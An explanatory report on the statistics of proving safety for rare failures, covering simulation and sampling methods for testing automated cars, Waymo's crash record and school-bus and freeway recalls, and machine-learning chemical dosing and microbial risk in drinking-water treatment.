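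Even within a listed scenario, there are gaps between the tested cases. Liu and colleagues propose a driving test for automated cars that assumes a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. They tested eight openly available autopilots and found that most could pass a hard case but fail an easier one. An autopilot may correctly brake in the hard case but wrongly keep going in the easier one. Commercial systems may be more consistent, but a tester would have to check that before relying on it.

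Computers can search for dangerous cases much faster than people can list them. Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, used the results of earlier simulations to choose the next one. On a simple two-lane highway, they found the failures of a motion planner with 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than an exhaustive grid. This is useful for debugging, but because the search targets failures, the number it finds doesn't measure how often they would occur on the road.

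A search can also find crashes that no driver could have avoided, such as when a simulated car swerves into the test car from a metre away. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator that aims for crashes that a model of a careful and competent driver would have avoided. By that standard, the tested system was at fault in 88.7% of the generator's crashes, about twice the share for the best of the other generators compared. A developer who counted every crash from those other generators would blame the car for many it could not have prevented.

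### Making danger common and correcting for it

Importance sampling keeps the efficiency of such a search and still yields a crash rate. Engineers simulate dangerous situations far more often than they occur, then give each result a weight to undo the exaggeration:

weight = probability of the situation in real traffic ÷ probability in the test

Suppose that one encounter in 100,000 is a very close cut-in, and that the car crashes in one out of 50 of these. The crash probability is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter, so ordinary simulation would need about 500 million encounters to produce 100 crashes. If the simulator makes half of all encounters close cut-ins, 10,000 encounters contain about 5,000 of them and produce about 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.00001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.00002, and

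estimated crash probability = 100 × 0.00002 ÷ 10,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁷

The answer is the same with one fifty-thousandth of the simulations.

Suppose the car also has a second flaw that nobody knows about, which causes a crash in one out of every five million ordinary encounters and doubles the true crash probability. The test contains only 5,000 ordinary encounters, so there is a 99.9% chance that none of them ends in a crash and the estimate is half the true value. In the remaining 0.1% of tests, a single crash with a weight of about 2 makes the estimate roughly 500 times too high. Statisticians call the method unbiased because these errors cancel out over many repetitions, but a developer who runs the test once will get one of these two wrong estimates.

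Liu and colleagues apply importance sampling to whole traffic scenes. At each moment, their simulator selects the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more probable, while the others drive normally. The simulator uses a model of human driving to estimate which manoeuvres are dangerous for the car under test, so it may too rarely simulate manoeuvres that people handle easily but the car does not.

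In 2023 Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues published a more ambitious version in *Nature*. They trained the surrounding vehicles by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. They called their method *dense* because it removes uneventful moments from the training data and leaves only the safety-critical ones. They also tested a real car on closed tracks with simulated traffic around it, and reported that the method sped up evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. Even the lower figure would reduce 275 million miles to 275,000, if the simulated traffic behaved like real traffic.

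The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on that condition. If close cut-ins are three times as common as the simulator assumes, the estimated crash rate from cut-ins is a third of the true rate, and running more simulations won't correct it. Liu and colleagues make simulated drivers occasionally overlook nearby vehicles, and adjust how often this happens until the mix of crash types resembles real statistics. Those statistics describe people driving among other people, who may behave differently around a car with nobody in it. The method also assumes that the car's own systems are working properly, so other tests are needed for failures such as the cameras not detecting a truck.

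Zhao and colleagues propose checking a simulator by comparing its failure rate with the rate on the road. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The tester wants 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than two percentage points, but the data support only 83%. Doubling the number of simulations raises this to 91%, and the simulator passes only after engineers improve it. The check works for near misses because they are common. A few hundred road scenarios would almost certainly include no deaths, so a simulator that also produced none would match the road results even if it were inaccurate.

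### Working up from near misses

Subset simulation, which engineers also use to estimate how often structures fail, reaches a rare event in steps. A developer runs 1,000 ordinary simulations and keeps the 100 that came closest to a crash. Small random changes to those 100 produce 1,000 new cases that are at least as dangerous, and the developer again keeps the closest 100. If it takes six steps to get to a crash, and one case in ten survives each step, the crash probability is

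(1/10)⁶ = 1 in a million

That takes about 6,000 simulations, whereas ordinary simulation would need a million on average to produce one crash. But the method can miss some kinds of crash, because each step builds on the last. If the first 1,000 cases contain many close cut-ins and no sign of trouble with pedestrians, the later steps will explore cut-ins in detail and may never produce a pedestrian crash.

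Using near misses from real roads avoids the problem of unrealistic simulation. Extreme-value methods fit a curve to the most severe near misses and extend it to estimate how often collisions happen. One common measure of severity is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, where zero means a crash. If a fleet records 1,000 gaps below 1 second, 100 below 0.6 seconds and 10 below 0.2 seconds, the count falls tenfold each time the threshold drops by 0.4 seconds. Extending that trend to zero gives an estimate of about three crashes, even if the fleet hasn't had any yet.

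Near misses can be used to estimate crash risk only if crashes are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses. That is plausible for a car that follows others too closely, but much less so for one that handles everything it detects and occasionally fails to detect something. The Tesla at Williston did not slow down for the truck across the road, and a record of keeping comfortable gaps behind other cars would not have predicted that. A developer can partly test the assumption by checking whether cities or software versions with more near misses also have more crashes, but that again requires enough crashes to compare.

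### What test planners do without a shortcut

Carmakers already use the Poisson calculation for simpler systems. ISO 21448 contains an example for automatic emergency braking, where the hazard is that a car brakes for no reason and gets hit from behind. The example limits unnecessary braking to the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The calculation then gives the distance test cars must drive to show that the system stays within that limit.

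*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to compare ways of reducing the test driving needed. Several looked promising, but all had substantial gaps and none could fully replace road testing. The work was funded by Continental, an automotive supplier that would benefit from cheaper testing.

Betschinske and colleagues also quote a draft ISO document on cars that drive themselves but can ask a human to take over. The draft suggests about as much test driving for these cars as for the best driver-supervised systems. They point out that using the acceptable risk to calculate the test distance, as in the emergency-braking example, would give a distance too long to drive.

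## Waymo's crash record and its school-bus recall

By the end of June 2026, taxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. That is close to the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but the record is most informative about injuries, which are common enough to count.

### Crash rates through June 2026

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison covers 92 million miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. These were still Waymo's latest figures in late November 2026.

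| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo, per million miles | Human, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 13 | about 286 | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% (92–98%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |

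The counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages. Waymo shows its intervals only in graphs, so the intervals in the table come from a Poisson calculation that treats the human rate as exact and accounts only for chance. The 95% reduction in serious injuries is based on three crashes, and a fourth would lower it to 93%.

The totals include crashes that other drivers caused. Waymo's advantage is largest at intersections, where its cars had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. Across all locations, they had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians against an expected 93, and 9 with cyclists against 65. The gap is much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against 169, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car has less control over the driver behind it than over whether it runs a red light.

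Waymo's crash figures combine every software version it has used, so years of good results could mask a recent deterioration. The previous update covered 220.6 million miles through March 2026. Subtracting it from the June figures leaves 27 injury crashes in 50.7 million miles, or 0.53 per million, compared with 0.71 through March, and no additional serious injury crashes. Late reports could still raise the newest count, but there is no sign that safety has worsened.

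### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The benchmark starts with police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis use and leaves out freeways. As with Tesla's figures, including freeway miles would distort the comparison, in this case by making the human crash rate too low. Because freeways are excluded, the comparison doesn't show how safely Waymo's cars drive on them.

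Waymo then counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022 the United States had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. When two human drivers collide, the crash rate counts one crash against both cars' mileage, whereas a collision between a Waymo car and a human driver counts as one crash against the Waymo car's mileage alone. Comparing Waymo's rate with the 1.9 figure would therefore make Waymo look about 1.8 times worse than it should.

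Location matters too, because dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. Waymo weights each part of a county by how much its own cars drive there, so the benchmark changes when they drive in different places. In San Francisco, the human benchmark injury rate fell from 7.25 per million miles in the March update to 6.71 in June. If the method stayed the same, the benchmark for the miles added that quarter was only a little over 4, which would fit an expansion into quieter areas.

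The last adjustment accounts for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police. Dividing the police count by 0.68 raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the estimate for human drivers would be about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, and reporting habits differ between cities.

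Other parts of the comparison disadvantage Waymo. The company must report any alleged injury, however minor, and it doesn't correct for unreported human crashes in the airbag and serious-injury comparisons. It also can't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo's taxis do a larger share of their driving then than human drivers do, the human benchmark is too low.

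Some choices in the comparison favour Waymo. Empty taxis have no occupants who could be injured, although this can't explain the similar reduction in airbag deployments, since airbags work whether or not anyone is in the car. When Waymo can't get a police report in time, it marks the crash as "unknown" for serious injury, and even a few such cases could change the result because only three serious-injury crashes were counted. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car contributed to them. Police data omit untouched human-driven cars too, so the same rule applies to both.

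The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. It is the right comparison for estimating what happens when Waymo's cars replace average traffic, but too easy a standard for judging whether they drive as well as a sober, attentive person. The age of the cars seems to matter little. Waymo cites a study, done with the insurer Swiss Re over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

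### The Insurance Institute's count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by American insurers, adjusted for unreported crashes by removing minor crashes from Waymo's count instead of adding missing ones to the human count (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). The researchers read the descriptions in federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side.

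Removing duplicates, incidents off public roads and other unsuitable cases left 736 crashes from all companies. Of those, 159 (22%) were judged to be certainly or possibly worth reporting. Waymo's cars had 64 of these while driving without a human driver.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo, per million miles | Human, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
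| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.56 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95% interval for the overall reduction in crashes is 60% to 75%. Differences in where people and Waymo drive have little effect on the estimated reduction. If Waymo had crashed at the human rate in each area, it would have had about 192 crashes over the same mileage. It had 64, which is 67% fewer.

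The study's Austin estimate is too imprecise to show whether Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers there. Two crashes in 555,000 miles are compatible with a true rate of about 0.4 to 13 per million miles, or from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and had 11 injury crashes, compared with an expected 68. The study also included too few cyclist crashes to show whether the cars were safer around cyclists. There were three, and the interval ranged from 62% fewer crashes to almost four times as many.

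Judging whether someone would have called the police is subjective, but the crash reports broadly supported the researchers' judgments. They mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes the researchers had judged reportable and 16% of the others. The study is not fully independent of Waymo. Waymo supplied its mileage data, since no federal rule requires companies to report mileage, and two of the researchers had previously worked with Waymo employees to write guidelines for such comparisons.

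Teoh and colleagues found an overall reduction of 68%, lower than Waymo's 82%, mainly because they also counted crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, they found 0.28 per million miles against 1.49, a reduction of 81%. The close match with Waymo's figure is partly luck, because another seven of the 64 crashes were nonfatal but may have caused injuries. If all seven did, the reduction would be about 72%.

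The two sources differ much more in San Francisco. Waymo has 90% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark there, while the institute found 35% fewer crashes of all kinds. The next table compares their human injury rates per million miles. The last column divides the institute's rate by 0.68, the same correction for unreported crashes that Waymo uses.

| Area | Waymo's benchmark | Institute's human rate | Institute's rate, corrected |
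|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.36 | 2.00 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.75 | 2.57 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 1.44 | 2.12 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.28 | 1.88 |

The correction explains nearly all of the difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco it leaves Waymo's benchmark more than three times as high as the institute's. The institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo gave more weight to the dense streets where its taxis operate. Waymo's approach is better in principle, because a human driver replacing the taxi would drive on those same streets. But it makes the San Francisco result depend heavily on a model of how risk varies within the city.

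In the four areas the institute covered, Waymo counted 176 injury crashes through June 2026. Over the same mileage, human drivers would have had about 557 at the institute's corrected rates, or about 379 at its uncorrected rates. Waymo's count is 68% lower than the first figure and 54% lower than the second, compared with the 82% reduction under the other benchmark. The periods and injury definitions don't match exactly, and the uncorrected comparison is unfair to Waymo because Waymo's count includes minor injuries that are missing from the human rates. Even so, Waymo has an advantage under every benchmark, though its size varies.

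San Francisco's police records may also miss more minor crashes than records elsewhere. Injuries occurred in 53% of the recorded human crash involvements there, compared with 29% in Phoenix. The damage threshold for a police report is $1,000 in San Francisco and $300 in Phoenix. If minor crashes are missing, the human rate of 2.40 is too low and the 35% reduction understates Waymo's advantage.

In the institute's data on front-to-rear crashes, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, although the uncertainty interval for that estimate includes no difference.

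### What the mileage can show about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving a driverless Waymo car in the federal reports through December 2024, but this was weak evidence of safety. Human drivers in the same areas had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 22 per billion miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce 1.1 involvements on average, with a 33% chance of none.

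This human rate is about twice the national death rate used in the 275-million-mile calculation, largely because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and leaves out freeways. At that rate, human drivers would have about six fatal-crash involvements over 271.3 million miles. Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because it says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. It includes deaths in the category of serious injury or worse, which contains three crashes. At most three of its crashes were therefore fatal, unless some fatal ones are still marked "unknown", and the conclusion depends on the exact number.

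| Fatal crashes involving a Waymo car | Chance of that many or fewer at the human rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 6.3% |
| 3 | 15% |

With zero or one fatal crash, the record would be good evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. With two, the evidence would fall just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and with three it would be suggestive at most. The table uses a regional human rate from 2021 to 2024, and a rate weighted towards the streets Waymo uses could change these chances considerably.

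A Waymo car can also be in a fatal crash without causing it, for example if a speeding driver pushes another vehicle into it while it waits at a red light. In the institute's study, the researchers judged that Waymo's car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes. A fair comparison of deaths caused would need to classify the human crashes the same way. If human drivers were mainly responsible for half of the fatal crashes they were in, they would be expected to have main responsibility for three over Waymo's mileage, and there would still be a 5% chance of their having it for none.

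If Waymo's true rate of fatal involvements were half the human rate, an exact Poisson test would need nearly 900 million miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At its spring 2026 pace, the fleet would reach that mileage in about three years, or sooner if it keeps growing.

Waymo also offers simulations as evidence. It reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This supports the claim that the software avoids some deadly human mistakes, but human crashes contain no examples of mistakes that only the software would make.

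### The stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, and wait until it turns off its flashing red lights and folds in its stop arm. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

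Austin's school district eventually documented 19 violations. In one, according to the district's letter as quoted by GovTech, a car passed the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving when children travel to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, then emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so and whether it planned a recall.

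NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Waymo's software had long included a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the path. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the update.

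Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a school bus. Engineers traced the cause in October after noticing more events, and Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December it decided to issue a formal recall, after its safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

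None of these events appears in Waymo's crash rates because there were no collisions. Even if the fault had caused a crash, the average would barely have changed, because encounters with school buses are such a small part of city driving. Children get off buses expecting traffic to have stopped, and a low average crash rate does not excuse a developer whose cars fail to stop.

### After the fix

On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished the update, one of its cars stopped for a school bus that was picking up students in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed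 the bus.

The software correction may have worked as intended that morning. The car stopped and sent a relevant question to a remote assistant, who answered it incorrectly. A safety argument for the update that covered only the software would have missed this cause of the same violation. A more cautious design would let a remote assistant tell a car to keep waiting, but would not let one mistaken answer override the cameras when they show an extended stop arm.

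NHTSA opened a further inquiry in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, to determine whether the update was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. The inquiry is not a finding that the update failed. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

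The update may have reduced the rate of violations even though most of the incidents came after it, because the fault was widespread for about nine weeks and the period since has been much longer. For example, if there were two incidents a week for the nine weeks before the update and 0.4 a week for the 50 weeks after it, there would be 18 before and 20 after, despite an 80% drop in the weekly rate. The later incidents do show that the update did not end the violations. To judge how much it helped, investigators need the number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars met before and after the update, which the recall report does not give.

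With that number, the update would be fairly easy to test. By the same arithmetic that gives 275 million miles for deaths, 3,000 varied encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the cars break the rule less than once in 1,000 encounters. A developer can collect many of these encounters from recordings and simulation, and others on a closed track. The tests would have to include the remote assistants as well as the software. In its report, Waymo says only that it installed the update after "successful validation".

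A similar sequence followed on freeways. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's cars had driven at speed into freeway construction zones, and the company began updating its software on 16 June 2026 and began resuming freeway trips on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. Starting 11 November, California barred the cars from its freeways, citing "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

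Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. Again nobody was hurt. For now the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. This requires much simpler evidence than another software change would, because Waymo only has to show that the cars stay off them. At the same time, Waymo issued a separate recall to address cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled them to.

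### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo says it decides whether a new version is safe enough by testing it against acceptance criteria, not by using its crash statistics. The criteria cover three areas: vehicle design, driving behaviour, and service operation. Waymo then argues in a safety case that meeting them should leave no unreasonable risk, and it uses crash data collected afterwards to check the process. One test compares the software's ability to avoid collisions with that of a modelled driver who is unimpaired and watching the hazard. This is a stricter standard than the average driver in the public benchmark.

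This structure is sensible, but Waymo's summary does not give the scores a release needs to pass, so an outsider cannot tell how close a release came to failing. The August 2025 release went into service with a fault in how it followed a well-known traffic rule. Replaying recordings of stopped school buses through the new software is an obvious test for such a fault, though the software's decision to start moving might depend on details that a replay does not reproduce. The recall report does not say whether Waymo ran this test before the release.

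Crash data provide a slower check. In spring 2026, Waymo's fleet drove about 17 million miles and had roughly nine injury crashes each month. At that pace, a software release that doubled the injury rate everywhere would probably stand out within a month or two, after people had been hurt, but one that was dangerous only near school buses might never show up in the data.

Outsiders can check more of Waymo's crash record than of most companies'. Waymo publishes its mileage by area, the federal report number for each crash and the data behind its benchmark, so researchers can recalculate the comparisons, but they have to trust Waymo's mileage figures. Companies can redact parts of the crash descriptions they send to NHTSA, and Teoh and colleagues found some that were redacted entirely. They recommend that the government require every operator to report its miles by month, place and mode of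 operation. They read hundreds of descriptions by hand, which will not be practical for much larger fleets.

None of those crash files would have revealed the school-bus problem. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, so the district had evidence that did not depend on Waymo's sensors or on anyone being hurt. Regulators could seek equivalent evidence across a whole fleet by requiring companies to report how often their cars encounter a stopped school bus, a closed lane or a police officer's signal, and how often the cars respond incorrectly.

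## Machine learning in drinking-water treatment

Unlike Waymo, which can count its injury crashes, a water utility can almost never count the infections its water causes, so it has to base its safety argument on how well each stage of treatment works. Machine learning models now influence some of those stages, mostly by recommending chemical doses.

### From the river to the tap

A conventional plant stirs coagulant into river or lake water so that particles clump together and sink in a settling basin. Sand filters catch most of what remains. Chlorine, ultraviolet light or both then disinfect the water, and some chlorine stays in to protect it in the pipes.

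The coagulant dose matters because it affects whether a filter removes *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that causes severe diarrhoea. The parasite is about 5 micrometres across, far smaller than the gaps between the sand grains in a filter, so the filter holds it only if coagulant has made it stick to something. Too little coagulant lets parasites through, but too much can also stop particles from clumping. The right dose changes as the river water changes.

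*Successful prediction for coagulant dosage and effluent turbidity of a coagulation process* (2023) identifies the changing raw water and the long lag in coagulation as the main difficulties. In the study, a neural network predicted the dose with an average error of 2.4% to 5.7%. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, worked better as a soft sensor for predicting the turbidity of the treated water.

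Chlorine dosing needs a similar balance. Dirty water uses up chlorine before it can kill microbes, while an overdose produces more by-products, some of them linked to cancer. Many plants use an ordinary feedback loop, in which an analyser measures the remaining chlorine and a controller adjusts the pump. A learned model can help by predicting how much chlorine the water will use up, but small plants often lack the records to train one. Sato, Belo and colleagues (2025) tried to address this problem in *Hybrid machine learning model for disinfectant dosing in small-scale water treatment*. Soft sensors can also estimate by-products, which otherwise require laboratory analysis.

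### Dosing tools in use

In 2018, the water company TRILITY installed two tools, one for coagulant dose and one for filter performance, in ten conventional treatment plants in South Australia's Riverland. The tools went into full production in 2019, and the company reviewed the results a year later, according to *Hybrid machine learning process improves operations in South Australian trial* (2020). They combine machine learning with conventional process models, and their outputs support decisions by the company's operations and engineering staff.

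A year of routine use at ten plants is a serious trial, but the account comes from the company that built the tools. The Riverland plants all lie along one river, the Murray, so they tend to get difficult water at the same time. This makes them a much weaker test of how the tools handle a flood than ten plants on different rivers would be.

A separate decision-support tool, designed for plants with limited resources, uses a random forest trained on 2,556 past jar tests to predict the turbidity of settled water. The software plots predicted turbidity against dose, and operators use the curve to choose a dose. The model explained 92% of the variation in its training data, with a typical error of 0.11 NTU, but only 76% in data not used for training.

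Tests on unseen data can still overstate a model's accuracy if developers assign readings to the training and test sets at random. A plant's readings at 10:00 and 10:15 are nearly identical, so many test readings will have a near-copy in the training set. Holding out whole weeks makes the test fairer, and holding out a whole flood makes it fairer still.

Huang, Chen and colleagues point out in *A precise dosing system based on a coagulation reaction model* that most learned dosing models copy operators' judgements, which vary from one operator to the next. If the night shift regularly underdoses, a model that accurately reproduces its doses will underdose too, so a 3% error against the doses operators chose can mean a larger error against the best dose.

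Some systems set the dose automatically. Liu (2016) tested one at full scale that used several online measurements to control coagulant in real time. It gave more consistent results than dosing in proportion to flow and used up to 10% less coagulant. Such savings are a main attraction of these systems, but they also require caution, because a controller tuned to save chemicals will tend towards the lowest dose that still looks acceptable.

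### Three organisms per million litres

US regulators have long used a goal of at most one infection per 10,000 people a year from drinking water. Suppose a person drinks one litre of unboiled tap water a day, and each *Cryptosporidium* organism swallowed has a 0.09 chance of causing an infection. At these low concentrations the daily risks simply add up, so if *C* is the number of organisms per litre,

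yearly risk = 365 × 0.09 × *C*

Setting this equal to 1/10,000 gives *C* = 0.000003, or about three organisms per million litres. One person would take more than 2,700 years to drink a million litres.

The figure of 0.09 now looks too low. It falls within the range of 0.04 to 0.16 that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used for its 2006 rule on *Cryptosporidium*, but the World Health Organization's drinking-water guidelines use 0.2. Michael Messner and Philip Berger of the EPA reanalysed the human infection data in 2016 and found that the chance could be as high as 0.72.

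| Chance of infection per organism | Tolerable organisms per million litres |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.72 | 0.4 |

The choice of target matters about as much. The World Health Organization sets its target by healthy life lost rather than by infections. Based on its figures for *Cryptosporidium*, that target allows roughly one infection per 1,000 people a year, ten times as many as the American goal.

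Utilities cannot check any of these concentrations directly. To show with 95% confidence that the water contains no more than three organisms per million litres, a laboratory would have to examine about a million litres and find no organisms. The same calculation gives the figure of 275 million miles for a car. Laboratories usually filter between ten and a thousand litres, miss some of the organisms and report results days later.

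Counting sick people works no better. In a city of 500,000, the target allows 50 infections a year. If 0.5% of residents have watery diarrhoea from other causes in any month, there are 30,000 such cases a year. A tenfold rise in infections from the plant would add at most 450 cases, spread over the year and hard to tell from the rest. Many of the people infected would never see a doctor, and few doctors would order the right test.

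### Credits for each barrier

Regulators avoid the measurement problem by giving each treatment stage credit for the share of organisms it removes or inactivates. They express it on a logarithmic scale:

log removal = log₁₀(concentration before ÷ concentration after)

A one-log reduction is 90%, two logs 99% and three logs 99.9%. A plant's total credit is the sum of the credits for its successive treatment stages. As an example, a hypothetical plant draws from a river with one organism in every ten litres.

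| Point in the plant | Credit | Organisms per million litres |
|---|---|---|
| River | | 100,000 |
| After coagulation, settling and filtration | 3 logs | 100 |
| After ultraviolet light | 2 logs | 1 |

Chlorine gets no credit against *Cryptosporidium* because drinking-water doses barely affect the parasite. It does get credit against bacteria and viruses, based on its concentration multiplied by the contact time.

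A plant keeps its credit for a treatment stage only while its instruments show that the stage is working. In the United States, a conventional plant gets three logs of credit for *Cryptosporidium* if its filtered water is at or below 0.3 NTU in 95% of each month's measurements and never exceeds 1 NTU. Staying at or below 0.15 NTU can earn another half log. Operators must also monitor each filter continuously and record its turbidity every 15 minutes, so that they can detect one bad filter even when the average is acceptable.

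Turbidity is an indirect measure of parasite removal, because a turbidimeter measures scattered light and cannot distinguish a parasite from a speck of clay. The credit is based on the assumption that a filter that stops clay also stops parasites, which studies on pilot filters broadly support. But the relationship is imprecise, and a plant with clear water can still let some organisms through.

Quantitative microbial risk assessment combines these figures to estimate the yearly risk of infection. An analyst estimates the concentration of organisms in the source water, reduces this by the log removal of each stage, multiplies by the amount people drink and applies the chance of infection per organism. For the plant in the table, the result is about one infection per 30,000 people a year, well within the target. A good assessment uses a range of values for each step instead of a single average,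 because a few high-risk days can account for most of the yearly risk.

### When a dosing error meets a storm

Suppose a wrong coagulant dose cuts removal by settling and filtration from three logs to one for a day, and a storm raises the number of organisms in the river thirtyfold for a day. The ultraviolet stage keeps working throughout. These figures are invented.

| Bad days in the year | Infections |
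|---|---|
| None | 1 in 30,000 |
| One storm day with the right dose | 1 in 28,000 |
| One day with the wrong dose and a normal river | 1 in 24,000 |
| One of each, on different days | 1 in 22,500 |
| Storm and wrong dose on the same day | 1 in 3,300 |

Either problem alone hardly matters, but when both occur on the same day their effects multiply. That day carries 3,000 times the risk of an ordinary one, which is enough to put the plant over the target for the whole year.

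Learned models are prone to this coincidence because storms bring water that is rare in their training data. Vaquet and colleagues note that records from water networks contain far fewer measurements of rare events such as extreme weather than of normal operation. The problem is hard to see in the average error. A model that is off by 3.5% on 361 days of the year and doses half of what is needed on the other four has an average error of 4%, which is within the range reported for the neural network above.

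A storm can muddy the water and clog the inlet's turbidity sensor with debris at the same time. If the sensor keeps reporting clear water, the model will recommend a dose that suits that reading rather than the actual water. Liu found that real-time dosing depends heavily on accurate online measurements and therefore needs good detection of sensor errors. Operators can find some of those faults by comparing readings from different instruments in the plant's operating records.

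An analyst who treats bad doses, storms and sensor faults as independent will badly underestimate the risk, just as a carmaker does by multiplying the error rates of two sensor channels. It would be more useful to report a dosing model's error separately for the worst 1% of raw water, along with the number of storms in the test.

### Milwaukee and Walkerton

The two best-known modern failures of North American drinking water show how late a utility can find out that its treatment has failed, though neither involved machine learning.

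In the spring of 1993, *Cryptosporidium* passed through one of the two plants that treat Lake Michigan water for Milwaukee, Wisconsin. William Mac Kenzie and colleagues described the outbreak in the *New England Journal of Medicine* a year later. The plant's treated water became unusually cloudy from about 23 March, and its turbidity peaked at 1.7 NTU even though staff had increased the coagulant. The water still met the standards of the time. Staff were measuring turbidity only once every eight hours, and a monitor that could have helped them set the coagulant dose was not in use because it had been installed incorrectly.

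State health officials heard about the outbreak on 5 April, after large numbers of hospital workers, teachers and students had stayed home sick. The city told residents to boil their water on 7 April, two weeks after the turbidity rose. Although the outbreak was one of the largest on record, laboratories confirmed only hundreds of infections, and the usual estimate of 403,000 people ill comes from a telephone survey. Over the next two years, death certificates listed the infection for 54 residents, most of whom had AIDS.

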